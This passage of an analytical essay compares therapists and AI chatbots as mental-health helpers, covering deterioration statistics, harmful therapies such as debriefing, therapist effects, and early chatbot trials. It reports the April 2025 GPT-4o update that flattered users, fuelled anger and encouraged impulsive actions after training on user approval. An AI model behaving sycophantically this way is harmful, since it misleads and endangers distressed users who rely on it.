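A lower rate of deterioration means that a treatment prevents more deterioration than it causes, but it can still cause some. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 depressed people would get worse without help. If all 1,000 receive a treatment that prevents 60 of those 80 from getting worse but makes 20 of the other 920 worse, 40 people deteriorate, half of them because of the treatment.

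If a trial finds deterioration in 8% of people without a treatment and 4% of people with it, the risk ratio is 0.5. For every 1,000 people treated, the treatment could have prevented 40 cases and caused none, prevented all 80 expected cases and caused 40 others, or had an effect between these extremes. The two percentages can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody can observe the same person with and without the treatment. By the same reasoning, the trials of unguided programmes are compatible with anything from no harm to harm in 5.8% of users. The upper figure is very unlikely, since it would mean that the programmes prevented every case that would otherwise have occurred.

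Researchers can narrow the range by looking for groups of people who do worse with the treatment than without it. Ebert and colleagues tested 25 subgroups and found one such group. Among people with low education, 10.2% deteriorated with guided self-help and 6.3% without it. The relative risk was 1.72, but the confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 5.61, so the programmes may instead have protected this group. Chance could also produce one such result among 25 subgroups, and education did not predict deterioration in the unguided trials.

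The finding is worth following up because people with low education benefited as much as everyone else by the usual measure. In both groups, the programmes produced about one extra responder (someone who reliably improved) for every 3.2 people treated. If the higher deterioration rate is real, measuring only improvement would miss the greater harm to people with low education. Ebert and colleagues suggest that some people may have found the written material hard to understand and lost hope. They recommend monitoring people with low education more closely rather than excluding them.

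### Debriefing after trauma

Sometimes a treatment makes people worse on balance. In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published a list of potentially harmful therapies. To qualify, a therapy had to cause lasting harm to clients or to others, such as their relatives, and independent researchers had to have replicated that finding. The list included boot camps for teenagers with behaviour problems, techniques for recovering supposed memories of abuse, and critical incident stress debriefing, a session held shortly after a traumatic event.

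Williams, Botanov and colleagues later rechecked the evidence behind the list in *Potentially harmful therapies*. They examined whether the studies had reported their statistics correctly, whether they were large enough, and whether the results favoured harm over no effect or benefit. They found evidence that some of the therapies cause harm, but most of their measures were ambiguous. Studies of harm are often small, so proving a therapy harmful can be as hard as proving it safe.

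Debriefing began in the 1980s as a group session for emergency workers, and practitioners soon adapted it for individual victims of accidents and violence. Within days of the event, a helper would ask what had happened and what the person had thought and felt. The helper would then explain that distress was normal, describe the symptoms that might follow and suggest ways to cope. Expressing feelings early was supposed to prevent PTSD.

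In a trial reported in 1997, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues randomly assigned 133 adults who had been hospitalized with burns either to a debriefing session, alone or with a partner, or to no intervention. Thirteen months later, 16 of the debriefed patients (26%) had PTSD, compared with four of the others (9%). The debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress to begin with, despite the random assignment, so the session may not account for the whole difference.

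A trial by Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs, with people injured in road accidents, gave a clearer idea of who was at risk. Among people who started out with severe intrusive memories, those who had been debriefed were still distressed three years after the accident, while those who had not been debriefed had recovered. Reviewers who pooled the trials of single-session debriefing found that it did not prevent PTSD.

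It isn't certain why debriefing would do this. One explanation is that a single session stirs up the memory and ends before the distress subsides. Trauma-focused CBT, one of the best treatments for PTSD, also has people go back over what happened, but repeatedly over several weeks and after they have already developed the disorder. Going back over a trauma may help or harm depending on when people do it and how much.

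Debriefing also offered several of the common factors: an attentive listener, a credible explanation of the person's distress and hope of avoiding something worse. Many people who received it said it was helpful. An AI helper could unintentionally do something similar if a user described an assault on the night it happened and the system kept asking for more detail.

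## Differences between therapists in how many clients get worse

A therapist effect of 5% on average outcomes does not show whether bad outcomes are spread evenly across therapists or concentrated among a few. Studies that count bad outcomes suggest that therapists differ a good deal in how many clients deteriorate, and more clearly in how many drop out. These studies did not measure rare, serious harm. But under ordinary statistical assumptions, a therapist effect that looks small implies that such harm is many times more common among the worst therapists' clients than among the best therapists' clients.

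### Dropout and deterioration among 85 therapists

Saxon, Barkham and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Therapist Effects to Patient Dropout and Deterioration*, used records from UK counselling and psychology services between 1999 and 2008. They kept only therapists who had recorded how therapy ended for more than 90% of their clients, so that no therapist could look good by leaving out bad cases. That left 85 therapists with 10,521 clients. Before therapy, the clients filled in the CORE-OM, a questionnaire on wellbeing, symptoms, functioning and risk that is scored from 0 to 40.

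Of the clients, 33.8% dropped out, more than half of them before the third session. Individual therapists' dropout rates ranged from 1.2% to 73.2%. After adjustment for case mix, 20 therapists lost significantly more clients than average, with an average dropout rate of 49%, and 13 lost significantly fewer, with an average rate of 12%.

The researchers measured deterioration among the 6,405 clients who had completed therapy, attended at least two sessions and filled in the questionnaire again at the end. They counted clients as deteriorated if their scores had worsened by more than one point, and 4.5% met that threshold. The rate ranged from 0% to 15.4% across therapists. Four therapists did significantly worse than average, with rates of 11.8%, 12.1%, 14.1% and 14.9%, and one did significantly better. The other 80 did not differ significantly from average and had a mean rate of 4.6%.

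Saxon and colleagues put the therapist effect at 12.6% for dropout, with a 95% interval from 9.1% to 17.4%, and at 10.1% for deterioration, with an interval from 4.9% to 17.8%. These percentages need some care, because the outcome is now a yes or no instead of a score. The model for dropout is

log odds that client i of therapist j drops out = average + case-mix adjustment for client i + u(j)

As before, u(j) is what therapist j adds. A yes-or-no answer gives no direct measure of how much clients of the same therapist differ, so analysts use a fixed variance of 3.29, which comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The variance of u for dropout was 0.483, which gives

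0.483 ÷ (0.483 + 3.29) = 0.128

This is close to the published 12.6%. The percentage describes an assumed underlying tendency to drop out, not the yes-or-no outcomes. Saxon (2017), in *Investigating variability in multilevel models*, warns that other methods for such outcomes can produce very different estimates of therapist effects.

Clients' circumstances mattered too. Unemployed clients had 2.7 times the odds of deteriorating, and clients who had thought of hurting themselves had 1.55 times the odds. Given a therapist effect of 10.1%, unemployment raises the odds about as much as having a therapist at the edge of the worst 5% instead of an average one.

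### How firm the deterioration result is

One point is a tiny decline on a 40-point scale. The usual threshold for reliable change on the CORE-OM is five points, but only 67 clients deteriorated that much, and 44 of the 85 therapists had no such client. The model did not give stable estimates with so few cases, so the researchers lowered the threshold. They also argue that because most clients can expect to improve, a service should worry about a decline smaller than the gain it would accept as proof of improvement.

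That is reasonable for an early warning. But given the spread of starting scores and the questionnaire's reliability over a month (0.88), a client whose condition had not changed would have roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring more than a point worse. So many of the 287 clients counted as having deteriorated had probably not got worse, though therapy had failed to help them.

The four worst therapists also had higher rates of reliable deterioration, at 1.5%, 3.5%, 3.1% and 3.0%, compared with 1.1% for the average group. Saxon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identified the right therapists, but probably very few clients reliably deteriorated. The smallest caseloads that fit these percentages are 58 to 68 clients. With caseloads of that size, the first therapist would have had one reliably worse client and the others two each. That makes seven in all, compared with about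 three at the average group's rate. These clients also count towards the one-point rates that made the four therapists stand out, so they don't independently confirm the model's result.

The estimated therapist effect on deterioration is 10.1%, which is larger than the 5% to 8% that Saxon and colleagues cite for improvement. But the interval around the estimate is wide and includes that whole range, so therapists may differ no more in how often clients get worse than in how much clients get better.

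Counting only people who completed therapy may hide some of the harm. In the city service with 61 therapists, Saxon and colleagues found that leaving therapy early reduced a client's improvement by six points on the PHQ-9. Suppose two therapists each have 100 clients, and 4.6% of each therapist's completers deteriorate. Twelve of the first therapist's clients drop out, and 49 of the second's. If 15% of dropouts deteriorate, about six of the first therapist's clients get worse and about ten of the second's, although both therapists would have a published rate of 4.6%.

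The study also had too few sites (14) to separate differences between therapists from differences between their workplaces. A much larger data set supports the general finding that bad outcomes depend partly on the therapist. Mahon, Minami and Brown (2025), in *Predicting treatment success and failure using routine outcome data*, analysed data from 68,690 clients of 1,020 clinicians and found that the probability of success, failure or early ending varied significantly between clinicians.

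### Outliers that chance creates

The therapist with the highest deterioration rate of the 85, 15.4%, was not one of the four who were significantly worse than average. This is probably because the therapist had a small caseload, since two clients out of 13 getting worse would give that rate. Multilevel models reduce the effect of bad luck by pulling estimates based on few clients towards the average.

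An earlier study was more susceptible to chance. *Therapist Effectiveness* (Kraus, Castonguay and colleagues, 2011) compared 696 therapists, each with ten clients, on problems such as depression and substance abuse. A therapist counted as harmful on a problem if their average client had reliably got worse on it. Between 3% and 16% of therapists met this definition, depending on the problem. Therapists' results on one problem correlated only weakly with their results on another.

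Ten clients are too few to judge a therapist by. If 696 equally good therapists had ten clients each, and each client had a 5% chance of deteriorating, about 60 of the therapists would have a deterioration rate of 20% or more by luck alone, and about eight would have 30% or more. Averages are unreliable too with so few clients. If clients improved on some problem by an average of 0.3 standard deviations whoever treated them, about 17% of therapists would still see their ten clients get worse on average. Requiring the worsening to be reliable would lower that percentage.

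Chance probably doesn't explain all of the 2011 results. The clients of "harmful" therapists worsened by an average of 0.91 to 1.49 standard deviations, depending on the problem. If those are standard deviations of individual clients, chance alone would seldom produce declines that large, because it rarely shifts the average of ten clients by more than about 0.6. But Saxon and colleagues note that the analysis did not control for case mix. A therapist whose clients mostly started without substance abuse, and so had no room to improve on that measure, could look harmful without having done anything wrong.

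Small caseloads especially distort estimates of therapist effects on yes-or-no outcomes. Heinrich and colleagues estimated the therapist effect on dropout in three trials of the same online programme. The estimate was 7.5% (interval 0.1% to 20.9%) in the first trial, where therapists had a median of about 14 clients, and 0.3% and 0.4% in the other two, where the medians were 59 and 191. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the first estimate is too high because each therapist had so few dropouts, though therapists in that trial were also less qualified.

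A better way to identify outliers is to check whether their results repeat. Kraus, Bentley and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting therapist effectiveness from their own practice-based evidence*, rated 59 therapists on 12 kinds of outcome using each therapist's first 30 clients, then checked the ratings against the next 30, adjusting for case mix. Therapists' effectiveness was fairly stable, although it still depended somewhat on the problem, and those rated "exceptional" were more likely to stay above average, so some differences between therapists are real and lasting. It is harder to establish whether a therapist with unusually many bad outcomes would keep having them, because bad outcomes are rarer and 30 clients may include only one or two.

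### Losing clients and making them worse

Dropout is common enough for researchers to measure differences between therapists more precisely. *Therapist Effects on Dropout From a College Counseling Center Practice Research Network* (Xiao, Castonguay and colleagues, 2017) covered 10,147 clients and 481 therapists. About 16% of clients dropped out, and the therapist effect was 9.5%. None of the therapists' demographic characteristics explained it. In internet-delivered CBT, Feliciano and colleagues found a 2.3% therapist effect on completing treatment, which was higher than the effect on symptoms.

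Clients who drop out have not necessarily been harmed, since some leave because they feel better and others because they have moved house. The number of dropouts also depends heavily on how dropout is defined. Xiao et al. (2023) applied three definitions to 2,977 clients, based on attendance at the last session, the therapist's judgement and symptom change, and found very little overlap between them.

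Among the 85 therapists, those with higher dropout rates did not generally have higher deterioration rates. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.07, and no therapist was significantly worse than average on both. This is only weak evidence that the two rates are independent. With 85 therapists, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.28, and the imprecise deterioration rates would make any real correlation look smaller. If high dropout and high deterioration were unrelated, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 20 therapists with high dropout were among the four with high deterioration. Some clients who were getting worse may also have dropped out and so not been counted as deteriorating.

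A Dutch study nevertheless supports the idea that therapists can be good in one respect and poor in another. Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, followed 68 therapists and 5,582 clients at one large clinic, which assigned clients to whichever therapist was available. The therapist effect was 2.6% for symptoms and about 5% for dropout. Therapists' results on different outcomes were weakly correlated, with the strongest correlation at −0.32.

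Janse and colleagues grouped therapists with similar results. In the largest group, of 26 therapists, clients improved more than average, but about 22% dropped out. Another 15 therapists had equally good symptom results, and only 7% of their clients dropped out. The first group's results may overstate how much its clients improved, because many who left early had no final score. Even so, a service that looked only at symptom scores would have seen no difference between the two groups.

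### Why rare harm magnifies differences

Studies of this size can't measure how much therapists differ in harm that affects one client in a thousand, but we can calculate what a given therapist effect would imply. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the therapist effect is 5%, and 5% of all clients deteriorate.

1. The standard deviation of therapists' averages is √0.05, or 0.224. The standard deviation among clients of the same therapist is √0.95, or 0.975.
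2. For 5% of all clients to deteriorate, the cut-off must lie 1.645 below the overall average.
3. A therapist two standard deviations worse than the average therapist has clients who average 0.447 below the overall mean. The cut-off is then only 1.645 − 0.447 = 1.198 below that therapist's own average. Dividing by 0.975 gives 1.23 standard deviations, and about 11% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
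4. For a therapist two standard deviations better than average, the distance is (1.645 + 0.447) ÷ 0.975 = 2.15 standard deviations, and about 1.6% of clients deteriorate.

The worse therapist therefore has about seven times as many clients who deteriorate. If the bad outcome affects only one client in 1,000 overall, the cut-off moves to 3.09 standard deviations below the average. The outcome then affects 0.33% of the worse therapist's clients and 0.014% of the better one's, a ratio of about 24. The ratio grows because a bell curve thins out more steeply towards its end, so the same small shift makes a larger proportional difference there.

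The table extends the calculation to other outcomes. The last column compares two therapists whose averages differ by a d of 0.2, about the typical difference between two therapists picked at random.

| Share of all clients with the bad outcome | Therapist two standard deviations worse | Therapist two standard deviations better | Ratio | Ratio for two therapists 0.2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 24% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
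| 5% | 11% | 1.6% | 7 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.014% | 24 | 2.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.039% | 0.0010% | 41 | 2.3 |

Only about one therapist in 44 is at least two standard deviations worse than average, and about as many are that much better. A therapist two standard deviations below average and one two above also differ by a d of 0.9 in their clients' average outcomes, which is large. Between two more typical therapists, the risk of a harm that affects one client in 1,000 differs by a factor of two.

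The percentage of variance that therapists explain is a very poor guide to these ratios. Under the same assumptions, therapists account for about 1.2% of the variance in whether a client deteriorates, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1. For the one-in-1,000 harm, they account for about 0.07%, despite the 24-fold ratio. Nearly all clients avoid a rare harm whichever therapist they see, so knowing the therapist hardly helps predict who will suffer it.

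The worst tenth of therapists would have about 20% of the clients who deteriorate and 29% of those who suffer the one-in-1,000 harm, so most of the harm would occur with other therapists. If the worst tenth's clients all went to those other therapists instead, deterioration would fall by about 11% and the rarer harm by about 22%, which would be a worthwhile reduction.

Those therapists would be hard to identify. The 85 therapists had an average of 75 clients each in the deterioration analysis. With that many clients, a therapist two standard deviations worse than average would have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 1,000 clients, compared with about 6% for an average therapist. A therapist with one such case could easily be average, and most of the dangerous therapists would have none.

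### What the calculation assumes

The ratios depend heavily on the size of the therapist effect. For a harm that affects one client in 1,000, the rate among therapists two standard deviations worse than average is about 4 times the rate among those two standard deviations better than average if the effect is 1%, and about 110 times if it is 10%. The higher ratio may be relevant to the clients most at risk, since Saxon and Barkham found a therapist effect of 10% among the most distressed clients.

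The calculation also assumes that even extreme outcomes follow a bell curve. Researchers can check this reasonably well for a 5% deterioration rate but hardly at all for a harm that affects one in 1,000 clients. If extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve predicts, the ratios could be much smaller.

Another assumption is that each therapist shifts all their clients' outcomes by the same amount and that therapists differ in no other way. A therapist could instead help some clients more than usual and others less, which comparing averages would not show. Suppose two therapists have the same average, but outcomes are 20% more spread out among the second one's clients. A type of harm that affects one in 1,000 clients overall would then affect 0.08% of the first therapist's clients and 0.41% of the second's, more than five times as many.

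Most importantly, the calculation treats serious harm as an extreme case of poor improvement, so it assumes that whatever makes a therapist less effective also makes them more dangerous. That may be true when a client's depression gradually worsens. It is less plausible when harm follows from a particular act, such as starting a sexual relationship with a client or ignoring a suicide plan, because a therapist who does such things may get good results with all their other clients.

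Suppose five therapists in every 100 cause all of a certain harm, and it affects one client in 1,000 overall. Each of the five then harms 2% of their clients. If a harmed client ends up three standard deviations worse off, the average for each of the five falls by 0.06 standard deviations. That is about a quarter of the ordinary standard deviation between therapists, so the five would be hard to distinguish from their colleagues by average results. But if the harm came entirely from events outside therapy, such as a death in the family, and no therapist could affect the result, all therapists would have the same rate of harm after adjustment for case mix, however much their average results differed.

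The evidence on therapists doesn't show which of these cases is most common. A therapist's results correlate only weakly across problems and outcomes, which suggests that each therapist has partly separate strengths and weaknesses. This is a reason not to use average improvement as a measure of safety. None of these studies tested whether average improvement predicts serious harm.

For harm, therefore, the claim that the helper barely matters holds only for the individual client. With a one-in-1,000 harm, moving from one of the worst therapists in the calculation to one of the best lowers a client's risk by about three in 1,000, which the client would never notice. If 100,000 people made the same move, about 320 fewer would come to serious harm. Step 6 of the argument, that a helper's average result is enough to judge it by, fails even for human therapists, because two therapists can have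 the same average result and very different numbers of clients who come to harm.

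## How an AI system differs from a therapist as a helper

The calculations about rare harm assumed many therapists with small caseloads, but a handful of AI systems each serve millions of people. The quality of a single system therefore matters far more than a single therapist's, and a percentage of variance is a much less informative measure of the risk. An AI system can also supply some of the common factors better than others.

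### Selection and supervision

Universities choose whom to train as therapists, licensing boards set a minimum standard, and supervisors oversee beginners. Therapists who seriously harm clients can lose their licence. These filters remove some of the worst helpers before researchers measure outcomes, so the therapist effect would probably exceed 5% if anyone could practise. In the German online programme, where therapists adapted prepared texts under close supervision, the therapist effect was below 1%.

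AI helpers don't go through a common screening process. Each company tests its own systems and largely decides what to test for and which results are good enough. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found large differences in how much concerning behaviour chatbots showed, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring lowest and Grok-4 highest. The ranking partly depended on the user's vulnerability. The audit scored chatbots' behaviour, while the therapist studies scored clients' outcomes, so this doesn't prove that AI helpers differ more than therapists do. But the 5% figure from the therapist studies is no reason to expect AI helpers to be similar to one another.

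### Why a percentage of variance means little here

Researchers who estimate a therapist effect treat their therapists as a sample from a large population. The few AI systems that most people use are not a sample from a larger population, and the variance between them depends heavily on how many users each one has. Suppose one system leaves its users half a standard deviation worse off than the others do. Differences between systems explain about 6% of the variance in outcomes if half of all users use that system, but about 0.5% if 2% do, even though its users are equally worse off in both cases.

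Different AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In one data set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests that the companies train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods to make models helpful.

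In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) objects that how similar models look depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. If one wrong answer is more plausible than the rest, even unrelated models will often choose it, so the 33% baseline may be too low. Exam questions and forecasts are also very different from a conversation with someone in distress. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a person whom one chatbot fails to help will do better with another.

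Therapists can share faults too. Many practitioners adopted debriefing after trauma before trials showed that it could do harm. But the practice spread gradually, and not all practitioners adopted it.

### What counts as one AI helper

The name "ChatGPT" is too broad to identify a helper, because the model behind it changes. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested several systems on the same prompts about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of them, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%, compared with 0.4% for the purpose-built Ash. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations, including those of 240 people who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The safety ratings flagged 19% of these people's conversations with GPT-5 and about 28% of those with GPT-5.1. Differences between groups of users can't explain the gap, because the same people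 used both models, though they may have asked each one different things.

Versions of an AI system can also differ in ways an overall score hides. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that its successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by sending the same scripted messages, with the same instructions, to GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. They ran each model through 14 scenarios, five times each, and an automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10.

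| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The differences were much larger at particular moments. In a scenario with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored lower on advice, at 7.64 compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. The judge that gave these scores was a product of Michael Keeman's own company, and nobody had yet checked them against human experts' scores, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

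A company can also turn the same model into a different helper by changing the system around it. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety layer that developers can add to general-purpose models. With the layer, the models more often responded adequately when signs of a crisis emerged during a conversation.

Some philosophers instead treat the conversation as the helper. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports David Chalmers's suggestion that a thread of conversation with a consistent enough character could count as a lasting conversation partner, even if many computers take turns producing it. This view may fit the experience of someone attached to an AI companion. But a thread has only one user, so it can't have a deterioration rate. For judging safety, the most useful unit is a model version with its instructions and safety layers, for as long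 as the company leaves them unchanged.

### How stable a model's conduct is

Therapists bring their habits to every client, whereas a model's habits depend a good deal on the conversation so far. Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Move by Move* using ten kinds of therapist "move", such as asking for information, reflecting feelings back, explaining a problem and teaching a skill. Five licensed psychologists labelled therapists' turns in transcripts of real and simulated sessions. They agreed with one another only moderately, and an automated classifier agreed with them about as well.

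The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in two ways. In one, a model read a real session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, it led a whole session with an AI playing the client. When they continued real sessions, all three asked far more questions than the human therapists had, often after the client had already given enough detail to move on. When GPT led its own sessions, it asked questions nearly half as often and reflected feelings back three times as often. The models continued exercises that a human therapist had started but almost never started one themselves.

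Describing the ten moves in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, had little effect. Making each move a tool the model could select before replying roughly halved the average gap between the models and the human therapists. Even then, teaching a skill made up at most 2% of the moves in model-led sessions. So a model's behavior can be steered, but describing the desired behavior in its instructions may not be enough.

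Baldo and colleagues, who work at the health company Sword Health, did not measure outcomes, and behaving more like a therapist doesn't necessarily help clients more. The human sessions were also spoken, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the results give reason not to judge a model by one kind of conversation.

A model's general character can shift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely the internal activity of three open models matched their usual assistant character over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI playing the user. The match stayed close in conversations about coding or writing but weakened in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A weaker match isn't necessarily harmful, but it means a model's behavior on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how it behaves when someone confides in it.

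### Help without a last session

A therapist typically sees a client for about an hour a week and has days in between to reflect or consult a supervisor. Many services limit the number of sessions. A chatbot user can talk for hours every night, for years, and no one has to decide whether the conversations still help. In the NHS data, therapists' results differed more among clients who had more sessions. If AI helpers follow the same pattern, short trials will understate the differences between them.

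Unlimited use also makes the usual measures less reliable, because deterioration and dropout both depend on when help ends. A person who stops opening an app may have recovered, lost patience or become too ill to write. Researchers can instead give questionnaires on fixed dates, but they need to keep following people who stop using the app.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed an AI helper for its users within two days when it released an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would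 have used the new version in those few days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update had generally done well in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It had used approval both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it, so the tests were unlikely to reveal that the model was earning approval in the wrong way.

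By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its account includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### One helper with 100,000 clients

Suppose 1,000 therapists have 100 clients each, with the same therapist effect of 5% and average deterioration rate of 5% as in the earlier calculation. Some therapists will do worse than average and others better, but these differences largely cancel out across the group. About 5,000 of the 100,000 clients will deteriorate, and the total will nearly always be between 4,800 and 5,200.

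Suppose that one helper, drawn at random from the same distribution, sees all 100,000 clients. About 1,600 deteriorate if the helper is two standard deviations better than average, and about 11,000 if it is two standard deviations worse. The total has roughly a one-in-seven chance of exceeding 7,500. For a harm that affects one client in 1,000, the therapists would see about 100 cases in total, while the single helper could easily see anywhere from 14 to 330.

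The expected number of clients who deteriorate is 5,000 in both cases, but the risk of a very bad result is greater with a single AI version, because no other helpers' successes offset its failures if it is a poor one. Differences between individual conversations still average out over so many users, but a fault in the version itself does not. Each major update is also somewhat like picking a new helper at random.

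Having several systems reduces this risk less than one might think if they share strengths and weaknesses. When n helpers have equal numbers of users and their deterioration rates correlate at r, they spread the risk as well as this many unrelated helpers:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If deterioration rates across AI systems had a correlation of 0.5, five systems would give about as much information as 1.7 unrelated ones, and adding more would never raise that figure above 2. The 0.5 is a made-up example, because studies of exam answers and forecasts don't show how strongly deterioration rates correlate.

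There is also no evidence that effectiveness is distributed among AI helpers as it is among therapists. AI helpers could be better or worse on average, and more or less varied. The example shows only that differences between therapists that hardly matter when clients are spread across 1,000 of them can matter a great deal when everyone has the same therapist.

### Finding and fixing a shared fault

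Using one system for many people also has a large advantage, because rare faults are much easier to detect. If a fault doubles the rate of a harm from one client in 1,000 to two, a therapist with 75 clients will probably see no cases. A system with 100,000 users would have about 200 cases instead of 100, an increase that chance could hardly explain. By comparison, trials took more than a decade to show what was wrong with debriefing. Once the company found the fault, it could correct it for everyone at once, much faster than anyone could retrain 1,000 therapists.

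This advantage exists only if someone counts the cases. Companies can see conversations, but they seldom know what happened to the user afterwards. The fault in GPT-4o was easy to notice because it affected the tone of ordinary conversations. If the update had caused problems only for people who were becoming psychotic, most users might not have noticed.

A correction can also cause new problems for every user. If Keeman and Keeman's scores are right, OpenAI's newer models recognised crises better but gave unsafe advice more often. Some users may not want the correction. Keeman and Keeman report that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users because of a strong backlash.

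If researchers can tell good versions of an AI system from bad ones before release, everyone can use a good one. The best therapists can't see everyone, because each has room for only so many clients. It is also worth spending more on testing a helper when more people share it.

### Which common factors a program can supply

Step 4 of the argument is that a machine can supply the common factors. This is least controversial for one of them, a credible explanation of the client's problem. Internet programmes with no therapist involved already explain depression to their users, and a language model can fit the explanation to what the user has said. But it may not do so unprompted. Baldo and colleagues found that all three models rarely explained anything when they continued a human therapist's session, though GPT gave explanations much more often in its own sessions.

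Hope of improvement is more disputed, because it depends partly on who offers the help. Herbener and Damholdt argue that clients compare a helper with their idea of a typical therapist. Diplomas, professional dress and technical language make therapists more credible, and a chatbot lacks the professional standing that these signal. Chatbots could gain such standing over time. Patients now like internet CBT almost as much as meeting a therapist, and Herbener and Damholdt think this may reflect years of official recognition. People who fear prejudice may even have more confidence in a machine. Herbener and Damholdt suggest that a therapist could give the first sessions and then introduce the chatbot, to give it some credibility.

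They acknowledge that support for their theory is indirect. *A Narrative Review of the Active Ingredients in Psychotherapy* (Herbener, Klincewicz and Damholdt, 2024) found only 17 studies relevant to how chatbot therapy works, many with weak methods.

There is much more evidence on empathy, and it is mixed. Programs write empathic replies very well. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a paper on support after verbal harassment, people felt more heard (d = 0.82) and better able to cope (d = 1.15) after reading a language model's replies than after reading those of human experts. But people value the same words less if they think an AI was involved. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) found this even for replies labelled as human, when participants suspected that an AI had helped to write them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling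 and care.

An AI's better wording may make up for the effect of labeling it as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were accurately labeled. However, the review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people still tend to prefer human empathy when they have the choice. A program can therefore make people feel understood, at least briefly, without their seeing it as an equal substitute for a person.

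Being cared for is the hardest factor for a program to supply. Herbener and Damholdt argue that a therapist's warmth gives clients evidence about themselves. A client who expects contempt and meets acceptance may conclude that he is worth liking. If he believes that a chatbot has no opinion of him, its acceptance gives him no such evidence. Many therapists agree. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, one therapist said that what people find most helpful is knowing that another person cares about them. Therapists know their clients well, but their agreement does not test the claim, and they have an interest in being irreplaceable.

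Users react differently to empathetic messages from a chatbot. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant found the "mimicking" of empathy annoying, while another knew that the message was automated and still thought it kind. People vary in how readily they attribute a mind to a chatbot, and Herbener and Damholdt cite evidence that lonely people do so more. Under the contextual model, people with few good relationships have the most to gain from a caring therapist, and they may also be the most likely to feel that a chatbot cares about them.

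It is unclear whether that feeling would help them. In the British experiment, a month with a warmer AI left people's emotional health no better than a month with a colder one, but the participants were not seeking treatment. The studies of labels mostly measure how people feel about a reply, not whether they recover. A stronger test would give depressed people the same replies for several weeks, vary whether they believed a person was writing to them, and compare their symptoms at the end. Researchers would have to deceive some participants, which may be hard to justify with people who are ill.

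## Average results in trials of AI helpers

A randomised trial can show whether an AI helper improves people's symptoms even if nobody knows which common factors it supplies. In the trials so far, people with a chatbot ended up somewhat less depressed on average than people on a waiting list, while the results for anxiety are mixed. Very few trials have compared AI helpers with each other or with human helpers, and those few can't show whether the helpers are equally good.

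### Chatbots compared with no treatment

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first trial of Therabot. The researchers randomly assigned 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. In the first four weeks, they sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

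Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that by the eighth week, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Among users at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. Campbell reports effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, which are a better measure of what Therabot added because they account for improvement that would have happened without it.

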